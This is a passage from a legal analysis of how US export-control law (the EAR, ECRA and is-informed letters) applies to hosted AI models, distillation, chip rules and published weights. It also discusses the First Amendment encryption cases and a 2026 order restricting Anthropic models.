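Lawyers disagreed about how much the three opinions settled. DeButts (2014) thought the last one completed the explanation of how providers could serve customers abroad without a license. The National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) warned that providers could still trigger the rules unwittingly in several ways. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), which criticized the first two opinions, found the logic of the 2009 letter a bit at odds with normal export concepts. BIS also wrote in that letter that different facts might lead to different obligations. An AI developer can cite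 the opinions as strong evidence of how BIS has read its own rules, but not as a grant of immunity.

The 2016 definitions support the same reading. BIS explained that seeing equipment does not necessarily reveal the technology behind it, and a user of Fable 5 sees only its answers. The Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat seeing those answers as a release of the model's technology. A customer that sued over the order on June 23 made a similar argument in its complaint.

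The exclusion of object code from the deemed-export rule also supports the argument that remote use needs no license, but only for users inside the United States. A foreign employee in Chicago may run a controlled program on her own laptop, so it would be odd if she needed a license to use the same program on someone else's server. For a user in Paris, the argument has to rest on the fact that the company sent no code, because sending object code to France is an ordinary export.

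One rule that could support the government's position is missing from the published arguments. In December 2024 BIS added a paragraph on software keys, the codes that allow a customer to use a program. A key needs the same authorization as the software it unlocks, and if BIS later imposes a license requirement on the software, new keys need a license as well. An official could argue that the credentials for a Fable 5 account are such a key. However, the paragraph doesn't mention hosted services and seems to be about programs that the customer already has or is about to receive. If it also covered account credentials, nearly every foreign subscription to controlled cloud software would become an export, and BIS would have reversed its 2014 opinion without mentioning it.

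### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered filling this gap with the *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, which would let BIS regulate "remote access" as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network, to an item located elsewhere, if the commerce secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

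A hosted model would fit that definition if the model is an item. A French citizen using a model on a server in Virginia would be a foreign person with remote access whether he was in Ohio on a work visa or in Paris. The secretary would still have to make a determination before using the power, and the Commerce Department would have to keep the responsible congressional committees informed about any planned regulations.

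The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*). A companion bill by Senator David McCormick has been with the same committee since December 2025 (WTF Vote's *Remote Access Security Act*). Neither had become law by mid-November 2026. Either bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before ending in early January 2027.

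Rozenshtein infers from the House vote that members thought existing law did not cover remote use. The vote alone is modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power or remove a doubt. BIS's support for the bill is stronger evidence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advocated for it, apparently because the agency thought it needed a change in the statute.

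The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services", as the Harvard Law Review points out, but they rest on a different statute, whose wording does not apply to the EAR.

### Distillation as a form of transfer

The strongest counterargument is that a determined user can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. The release rule is meant to keep foreigners from acquiring controlled technology, whether from a document or by examining a machine. On this view, a laboratory that distills a model has inspected it and learned how to build something similar. "Inspection" in the EAR is not limited to looking, and in 2016 BIS gave touch and hearing as examples. Anthropic can hardly dismiss the danger, since it has itself reported such copying. The Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to make this kind of argument.

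According to the journal, object code has the same weakness. A skilled engineer can slowly and with difficulty reconstruct something like the source code from it, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a release. On this reasoning, the possibility of laborious extraction should not make access to a hosted model a release either.

That comparison is useful but incomplete. BIS wrote the object code exclusion into the regulation, and nothing shows that it did so because reverse engineering is hard. The comparison would also weaken if distillation became cheap and reliable, and it doesn't cover users abroad, to whom the exclusion doesn't apply.

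A better test is what a particular user has received. Someone who sends one prompt, or a hundred, gets the answers to those prompts and can't build a model from them. If there is a release, it happens at some point while a user is collecting answers on an industrial scale. BIS's statement about potential access applies directly to everyone else, because a person who merely could become a distiller hasn't received any technology. The argument would at most support a license requirement for bulk collection by foreign laboratories, and can't justify one for ordinary use, such as a student in Canada getting help with an essay.

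A laboratory that distills a model uses its own computers to train a different model with some of the original's abilities, while the original's weights stay where they were. The collected answers could be considered technology, as information necessary for developing the second model, but they would probably be EAR99 because no entry on the control list covers that model.

The 2016 rule also affects who would be responsible. BIS explained that when a thief uses a password to take technology out of a database, the thief causes the release. The owner of the database is liable only if it conspired with the thief or knew what would happen. A laboratory that distills a model through fake accounts looks much like the thief. The government could argue that a developer that publishes reports about distillation is aware that it is highly probable, which can count as knowledge under the EAR. That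 argument would support prosecuting a developer that ignored obvious copying, but it is much weaker against one that closes the fake accounts it finds.

### How the November 2026 rule reaches remote use

Chips raise the same problem as models. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips can rent them in another country, and under the 2009 opinion the rental is a service. The November rule avoids this problem by regulating the chips themselves. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older rules use "artificial intelligence".

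An exporter now needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, summed over all the chips involved. WilmerHale considers this low because the Diffusion Rule allowed low-volume orders of more than twice that amount without a license. BIS decides applications case by case. Data centers that only run recommendation systems for shops or social media are exempt if the exporter reports them.

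Shipping a chip abroad is an export on any reading, so BIS can attach conditions on its later use. The harder case is a data center that already has its chips and only later takes on a Chinese customer. BIS treats that as a change of end use, which since 2016 has counted as an in-country transfer when it happens within a foreign country. The operator may therefore need a license even though the chips have not moved.

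WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports all of this. It thinks BIS appears to be regulating remote access services as well as chip exports, which is a large exception to the 2009 opinion. Data centers that were already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a license, and the firm notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition the license would lift.

The rule directly affects some access to models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS reads it to cover a data center that rents computing power to a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". An American developer that runs its model on rented chips in Malaysia and sells access to a company in Shanghai could therefore create a license problem for whoever supplies the chips. Chips that never left the United States do not seem to raise the problem,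 because nobody has exported them, so this rule would not seem to stop the same company from getting the same answers from a server in Virginia.

The rule gives each side of the June dispute some support. BIS wanted to stop remote use but tied most of the control to a shipment, which suggests that it did not think remote use was already an export. However, it was also willing to stretch the idea of a transfer to cover what a data center does for its customers. BIS could write a similar condition for model weights, so that a developer that stores them abroad needs a license if it will serve certain customers from there. If the weights stay in the United States, BIS would have no such shipment to regulate.

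### Five cases

Assume a general-purpose hosted model whose weights the developer has not published, and no special letter from BIS unless one is mentioned.

If the developer copies the weights to a server in Toronto, the transfer is an export to Canada, because an item has left the United States. It probably needs no license now that 4E091 is gone. Under the Diffusion Rule, the developer could have used the license exception if the server met the security standards. A letter like the one in June, which covered every destination, would require a license. If the developer only keeps an encrypted backup in Toronto and does not share the keys, the transfer is not an export under the EAR, provided the encryption is strong enough and the data is unclassified. The developer could no longer rely on that exclusion if the server ran the model, because the server would have to decrypt the weights.

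When a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a model's weights in San Francisco, nothing leaves the country, so only the deemed-export rule can apply. Even if billions of numbers reveal nothing to a human reader, the rule also covers "otherwise transferring" technology, and a working copy of the weights gives her the whole model. If weights are technology, the developer has exported them to Canada, where they probably need no license. If they are more like object code, there is no export. A letter that covers the release of a model to foreign persons would apply to her if weights are technology, and this is the part of the June order with the firmest legal basis.

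Under BIS's published guidance, no license is needed when a user in Paris sends a prompt and receives an ordinary answer, because the model has not been exported and an answer that isn't technology is not an item. The June letter applied to that user only if "sending" a model out of the country includes letting someone abroad use it. Anthropic acted as though the letter applied, which was prudent for a company facing criminal penalties but is little evidence that a court would agree.

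If a permanent resident enters the same prompt from Ohio, sending her the answer is not an export under the EAR, because she is in the United States and is not a foreign person. This is true even if the answer contains controlled technology, and even under a letter like the one in June. If she then emails the controlled part to a cousin in Paris, she becomes the exporter.

Finally, the answer to the user in Paris contains a working exploit. The exploit is code that the server sent, so something has clearly left the United States, and the developer is the most likely exporter. But an exploit is normally EAR99 and can go to a private user in France without a license. If the answer also explains how to write intrusion software, the explanation may be controlled technology, though the exception for cybersecurity exports would usually cover it. The outcome could be different for a user in Iran,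 or for one who the developer knows will attack someone else's computer.

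## How a control is imposed: published rules, interim controls and letters

BIS has four ways to put a license requirement on a general-purpose AI model. It can add a new entry to the Commerce Control List, or place the model in 0Y521, a temporary category on that list for items that no other entry covers. It can treat the model as an emerging technology under ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4817). It can also send the developer an is-informed letter without changing the list.

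| Route | What officials must find | Who takes part | When it starts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control list entry | The control serves ECRA's security or foreign-policy aims | BIS and the White House budget office, with advance notice to Congress | On the date set in the rule | BIS publishes another rule |
| 0Y521 | A significant military or intelligence advantage, or a foreign-policy reason | BIS, with the agreement of the Defense and State departments | On publication | After a year, unless BIS renews it or writes a permanent entry |
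| Emerging technology | The technology is essential to national security | Several departments and the public | When BIS issues a rule or an interim control | No fixed date |
| Is-informed letter | An unacceptable risk of a forbidden use or user | The Commerce Department | On receipt | The department withdraws it |

### A new entry on the control list

BIS starts a listing by drafting a rule, sometimes to carry out a decision by the Wassenaar members. The White House budget office reviews the draft, and ECRA requires notice to committees of Congress before the EAR change. BIS may invite comments before a rule takes effect, as it did with the 2015 draft on intrusion software, but ECRA doesn't require it to. It can also issue an interim final rule and collect comments after the rule takes effect.

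The AI Diffusion Rule was an interim final rule that took effect two days before BIS published it, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Still, every developer could read the same text and check whether its models crossed the threshold.

Ending the control was less orderly, because the Commerce Department announced the rescission only in a press release. The regulation was still on the books, and companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the press release was a rule. BIS sent a replacement for the regulation to the budget office on February 26, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

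### The temporary category

BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created the 0Y521 classification for sensitive items that had no entry of their own. The Y is replaced by the letter for the type of item, so a model would be 0D521 if officials regarded it as software and 0E521 if they regarded it as technology.

The Commerce Department must first find that the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control. The Defense and State departments have to agree. BIS then publishes a rule that identifies the item, and from that day exporters need a license to send it to any country except Canada. BIS decides license applications case by case. After a year the item becomes EAR99 unless BIS has moved it to a permanent entry or extended the classification. The lawyers McBride and Palmeri say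 BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time. Exporters can't use the normal appeals process, but they can petition BIS to change the regulation. Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs* raises the question of whether BIS has ever granted such a petition.

A 0Y521 entry would have suited much of what the department seemed to want in June, since it is fast, covers almost the whole world and exists for unlisted items. An entry can describe an item by model number or in broader terms that apply to more than one company, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest on Mondaq that BIS could use an entry to publish the technical parameters that worry officials, so that all developers would know the limits. But the Commerce Department would have needed agreement from two other departments that Friday, and an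 entry would have left open whether using a hosted model is an export.

### Emerging technologies

Section 4817, reproduced on FindLaw, is deliberately slower. The President sets up a standing process in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments look for technologies that are essential to national security and not already controlled under certain other laws. Officials draw on public and classified information, and must consider how far a technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would keep it from spreading. The process must include public notice and a comment period.

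The commerce secretary then sets controls on the technologies this process has identified. At a minimum, he must require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. When deciding how strict the controls should be, he must consider the existing lists of restricted countries and the likely end uses and end users. The State Department proposes the same control to the multilateral regimes, such as Wassenaar. If a regime has not adopted it after three years, officials can decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control.

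Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes this as a "regular order process". The Commerce Department began it in November 2018 by asking for comments on how to identify emerging technologies. It listed 14 categories of interest, including artificial intelligence, as Ambrose (2018) reported. That category is broad, and the request was an early step that did not identify any particular technology for control.

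Section 4817 also lets the secretary act faster through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for ...". Lutnick relied on those words in June.

### Letters about chips

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that ECRA lets the Commerce Department send an is-informed letter about an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The EAR contain similar clauses for military uses. BIS decides that a risk exists and writes to the company, which must comply as soon as it receives the letter. Competitors that sell similar products may never learn of the letter.

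The best-known letters concern Nvidia. On August 26, 2022, the government told the company that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. BIS relied on its power to control exports for military end uses in a handful of countries. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) said that BIS rarely sent such letters. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in these chips, received a similar notice. Six weeks later BIS published a rule on advanced chips for the whole industry, which Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes as long awaited.

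In October 2023, BIS reversed the order. It announced new chip rules that were to take effect in November, then told Nvidia that the license requirements for several of its products applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). By 2026, Just Security was describing BIS's use of letters for chips and chipmaking equipment as fairly regular and often a precursor to public restrictions.

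The letter to Anthropic worked in the same way, but BIS had used the chip letters to cover the weeks before a general rule and had limited them to named countries. In June the department restricted two models worldwide, and no one has described a general rule in preparation.

It also ended the control by letter on June 30. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm points out that he gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

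### The military-intelligence rule

The regulation that Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is meant to keep even ordinary goods away from a few customers. In ECRA, Congress had directed the President to control Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence services and with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and BIS wrote new end-use rules in 2021 to carry this out. An American firm can normally sell an office chair to a school in Shanghai without a license, but it needs one if the buyer is the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

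BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* currently lists the military intelligence services of ten countries: Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Under paragraph (b), BIS may tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will be used by, or diverted to, one of these services. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

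Critics object mainly that the order applies worldwide while the rule it cites covers only ten countries. The Harvard Law Review finds the citation odd for that reason. Mayer Brown's note on Mondaq accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but says that using it to require licenses for every foreign person, whatever the country or end use, is without precedent. The wording also supports the critics, because "specific exports" is a strange way to describe every transfer of a product to anyone abroad. If BIS applied the presumption of denial literally, a hospital in Toronto would have faced that presumption under a rule aimed at Russian and Chinese spies.

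Another difficulty is that the definition of a military-intelligence end use is narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers work such as developing, operating or repairing items on the Munitions List, or certain other military items, in support of one of these services. Breaking into a ministry's email with the help of Fable 5 would not obviously qualify. The government could avoid this problem by relying on the end user instead, since the rule covers any item that goes to one of the services for any purpose.

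Alasdair Phillips-Robins called the letter "legally deeply flawed" when its text came out. In a post summarized in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (Phillips-Robins, 2026), he argues that there is no export here for the rule to restrict.

### The emerging-technology power

Section 4817 has no list of target countries, so it could support a worldwide requirement better than the military-intelligence rule could. An export-control expert told Reuters, in the story carried by the Miami Herald, that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

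Under section 4817, the secretary may control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", a process that involves several departments and public comments. Kessler's July testimony that the letter needed no interagency review is a reasonable defense of an ordinary is-informed letter under the EAR, but a weak one for a control under section 4817, which requires the interagency process first. Unless officials had already identified frontier models as an emerging technology, Lutnick had no basis for an interim control under that section.

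The critics have the better reading, because the text allows interim controls on technology that has been identified, not on technology that officials may identify later. The government could reply that interim controls are meant to be used before the full process is over, and would be useless in an emergency if officials had to wait for public comments. That is a sensible reason why Congress might have wanted such a power, but the text does not grant it.

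Congress also barred the secretary from using this section to control technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which includes the Berman Amendment's protection for "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review treats the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack, which is true of the regulations in general but not of this power. Whether a hosted model counts as informational material is disputed.

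### The best case for the government

An exporter can check a chip's delivery address, but someone who works for an intelligence service in Beijing can open an account on a hosted model from Toronto. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't sort its users by nationality on short notice. The military-intelligence rule covers diversion as well as direct sales, and it applies to the ten countries' services "wherever located". A license requirement for those countries alone would have stopped only agents who gave their real location. On this argument, the department had to cut off access for everyone abroad and then restore it for customers it trusted. The letter of June 26 did roughly that, after what Axios reports was an evaluation of "diversion risks".

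The department can also point to ECRA's broad instruction to regulate exports, and to the sentence in which Congress expressly approved controls by notice to one person. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the government had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework. Speed also matters, because if a model does give attackers a new ability, attackers may do the harm before BIS can finish a rule. Hoefer (2026), who would like officials to settle on a public standard, concedes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread.

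The diversion argument is too broad, however. A hostile service could use a false account to get anything sold online to foreigners, so the same reasoning would allow a worldwide control on almost any American software. The argument also does not explain why the first letter barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew.

It also leaves open how much risk is unacceptable. Hoefer distinguishes between testing what a model adds to the tools adversaries already have and testing only whether it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic would do well under the first test, given its results with weaker models, and badly under the second. Hoefer suspects that agencies will drift toward the second because it is much easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. Lutnick's letter did not commit the department to either test.

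### Why these decisions are hard to challenge

Companies usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes agencies consult the public on most rules and lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or poorly reasoned. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts functions under ECRA from the act's main provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, concluded that a similar exemption in an earlier export statute made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

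Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an official acted wholly outside the statute, but a company cannot win either kind by showing that the evidence was insufficient. Anthropic's best factual argument, that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results, would therefore have helped little in court unless the company could turn it into an argument about the limits of the department's power.

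Secrecy makes is-informed letters harder to challenge. BIS doesn't publish them, and the public could read this one only because reporters obtained it. The company that receives a letter often has good reason not to sue, since it will need licenses and goodwill from the same officials. Its customers may want to sue but aren't told the grounds. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. According to S&P Global, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the July hearing that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

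Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the government on national security. In Anthropic's separate challenge to the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

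That deference has limits. In a related case over the same dispute, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the government's justification for blacklisting Anthropic and wrote that "the record is slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She had an administrative record to examine, but in an export-control case ECRA's exemption removes the usual means of getting one.

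### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on June 23, is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion told the federal court in Washington that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the suit.

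MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond ECRA, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict foreign transactions in a national emergency. Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA, so Legion was presumably trying to block its use as a fallback. IEEPA would not be a strong fallback. The Harvard Law Review notes that the Berman Amendment limits it directly and that the Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

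Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers this Legion's most consequential argument, because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. The pending Remote Access Security Act supports the argument, since it is a sign that Congress has not yet spoken clearly. Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act looks weaker, because to get past ECRA's exemption, Legion would probably have to persuade the judge that an order ECRA does not authorize is not a function exercised under it.

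The department lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and no ruling had surfaced by early December 2026. The government can argue that the court has no order left to set aside. Legion could answer that Lutnick kept the right to impose the requirement again, and judges are wary of dismissing a case when the defendant can resume what it was doing.

### Questions from Congress and later steps by BIS

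Four House members, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) asked twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. They asked about the facts behind the order, whether the department had followed the interagency and public process for emerging technologies, who in the administration decides when access can resume, and whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters. They also asked whether the department would issue a public rule if it meant to apply the control generally.

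In July, Kessler testified about interagency review and said he expected the government to develop more rules on releases of frontier models. He said the June 2 executive order was the framework for now, but told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". In their August 3 letter, the senators addressed what authority officials have when they only ask a developer to hold a model back.

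The executive order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Spencer Fane expects the benchmarks used in that process to determine how often the government intervenes again. The benchmarks could give a future letter a firmer basis than the June letter had, but developers without access to classified material could not check their models against them.

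BIS's next published rule to deal with model weights, the chip rule of November 19, 2026, went in the other direction by removing 4E091.

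## Published weights and free speech

A developer that publishes a model's weights needs no license from BIS when someone in Beijing downloads them. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.7, unclassified technology and software count as "published" once the public can get them and pass them on without restriction, and the EAR do not apply to published items. University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* gives researchers the same advice, except for certain encryption software. BIS also excluded published weights from ECCN 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule.

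### Whether a developer can escape by publishing

In theory, Anthropic could have escaped the June letter by publishing Fable 5's weights. BIS can send such letters only about items subject to the EAR, and publication would have taken the weights out of the regulations. Officials could argue that the upload is itself an export, because the weights are still secret when the developer sends them. An older official supplement, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, supports the opposite conclusion. In its example, a scientist who sends a paper on a controlled subject to a publisher abroad needs no license, because the EAR don't cover technology "made public by the transaction in question".

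No company in Anthropic's position would want to publish its weights, since that would give away its main product and let anyone strip out the safeguards. But the exclusion for published weights perversely means that a developer may need a license to serve foreigners a dangerous model from its own servers, where it can refuse requests and close accounts, but needs none to give everyone the same model permanently.

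BIS could bring published weights under the EAR by narrowing the exclusion for published material, as it already has for two kinds of item. Published encryption software under ECCN 5D002 stays subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions. Files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun also stay subject to the EAR. Weights resemble the gun files in that a machine runs them and hardly anyone reads them.

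The ITAR's public-domain exclusion leaves much less room because it covers only certain channels of publication. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), unlimited release in any other form counts only after the responsible government agency has approved it. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed a new definition that would have recognized websites open to the public but excluded anything released without official authorization. Export Law Blog complained that this exception negated the definition. The current text contains neither change. Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea* warns programmers that posting source code does not by itself free them from export control. If a model were on the Munitions List, publishing its weights without approval would violate the ITAR.

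### The encryption cases

Officials have tried before to stop Americans from publishing software. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition. One of its officials said in a court declaration that as encryption spread, foreign targets could more easily keep information from American intelligence. Federal prosecutors investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann for putting encryption software on the internet, but closed the investigation in 1996 without charging him.

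Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. Officials said he needed one for his academic paper, the source code and a set of instructions that restated the code in English. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that he could publish the paper.

In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes this as the first such ruling. In December Patel held that the ITAR licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

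By then President Clinton had moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote similar restrictions into the EAR. Posting encryption code on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep it from leaving the country. The same code needed a license on a floppy disk but not in a printed book. In August 1997 Patel struck down these rules too, and the government appealed.

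In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the lower court's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher found that the export rules burdened scientific expression, because programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers. She also objected to the officials' "boundless discretion", since they could refuse any export that they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The rules lacked procedural safeguards too, because officials could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the result.

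The government did not argue that limiting the rules to exports made them harmless. Fletcher wrote that it could not have made that argument, because the issue was Bernstein's right to speak rather than foreigners' right to hear him.

The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). It might not have survived the rehearing, because support for it was weak even within the majority. According to Internet Library, Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher because source code is communication between programmers, but he also saw merit in the dissent. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules and the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. In 2003 Patel held that Bernstein lacked standing,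 meaning he could not show an injury that entitled him to sue.

Philip Karn, an engineer, brought a clearer test case. The State Department had told him that he could freely export *Applied Cryptography*, a book containing encryption source code, but needed a license to export a disk with the same code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him, holding that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing the disk's place on the Munitions List. The judge assumed that the code was speech but upheld the control because the government was concerned with what the code could do abroad, not with the ideas in it. An appeals court returned the case to the judge in 1997, after control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department. Looser export rules then ended the dispute before a higher court decided the speech question.

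Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his computer law course. In 1998 the trial judge held that the First Amendment did not protect the export of encryption source code because the code is mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment does protect source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and told the trial judge to reconsider the case under the new export rules.

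Those rules, which dated from January 2000, let anyone post encryption source code on the internet without a license if they told the government where it was. Companies could sell most mass-market encryption abroad after a one-time technical review.

Of the appeals court rulings on speech and software exports, only the Sixth Circuit's in Junger's case is still binding. It protects source code as speech, but only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. No appeals court ruling now in force holds that requiring an export license for software is unconstitutional. The cases also left open whether object code, the closest thing to model weights, is protected, and how strong a security reason the government would need to require a license.

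### Whether weights are speech

If publishing weights is speech, a rule requiring a license before publication is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. If it isn't speech, the government needs little more than a rational basis for the rule. Courts apply an intermediate test to conduct that is partly expressive, which comes from the 1968 case that David O'Brien lost after burning his draft card in protest. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* explains that, under this test, a regulation must further a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

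One argument that weights are speech is based on what developers train them on and what they produce. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" themselves, though it admits that this is contestable. A second argument, drawn from the encryption cases, is that researchers publish weights so that others can examine, modify and build on them, much as Bernstein wanted to share Snuffle.

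The main argument against First Amendment protection for model weights is that people don't use them to communicate with each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts weights with source code, which humans use to express ideas, and says that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

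The fact that people can't read weights doesn't settle whether they are protected speech. A music file is also a string of numbers that only a machine can use, yet a ban on distributing a protest song as a file would plainly be censorship. The file is protected because somebody wrote the song to say something, so the comparison helps weights only if a model's answers are also somebody's expression. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that they are not, because a model can give an opinion that its user and everyone at the company that made it would reject. On that view, weights are more like a machine than a recording. But the essay accepts that weights and outputs have some First Amendment dimension, so a law regulating them could still be unconstitutional.

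The argument that weights are functional rather than expressive is stronger when officials are concerned about hacking, because an exploit does damage whether or not anyone reads it. It is weaker when a rule targets the content of a model's output, such as political opinions. A court could well uphold a control on publishing weights that is meant to prevent hacking but treat one that targets opinions as censorship.

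In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that lawmakers should include First Amendment protections in any licensing system without waiting for an answer. In the encryption litigation, Fletcher faulted the 1996 rules for lacking such protections, citing their vague criteria, open-ended delays and absence of judicial review. Mark and Scher think that a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court would probably survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights turn out to be protected speech.

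This approach would be slower, and a judge might have to see classified evidence, but a control would be less likely to fail in court during an emergency. Developers would gain the same protections even if courts decided that weights are not speech. The June letter included none of the three protections. Lutnick gave no criteria for granting a license or lifting the requirement, and ECRA bars ordinary judicial review.

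### Outputs and the right to receive them

Users have a separate claim, which doesn't depend on whether weights are speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that two doctrines protect what a model writes. The first is the right to receive information, under which Americans may encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. The Supreme Court applied it in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The second is the right to editorial control, which Barthold says covers a developer's choices about training data, alignment and guardrails.

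The right to receive information belongs to the reader, so it doesn't depend on whether a model has opinions of its own. Mark and Scher likewise expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, without giving the model rights.

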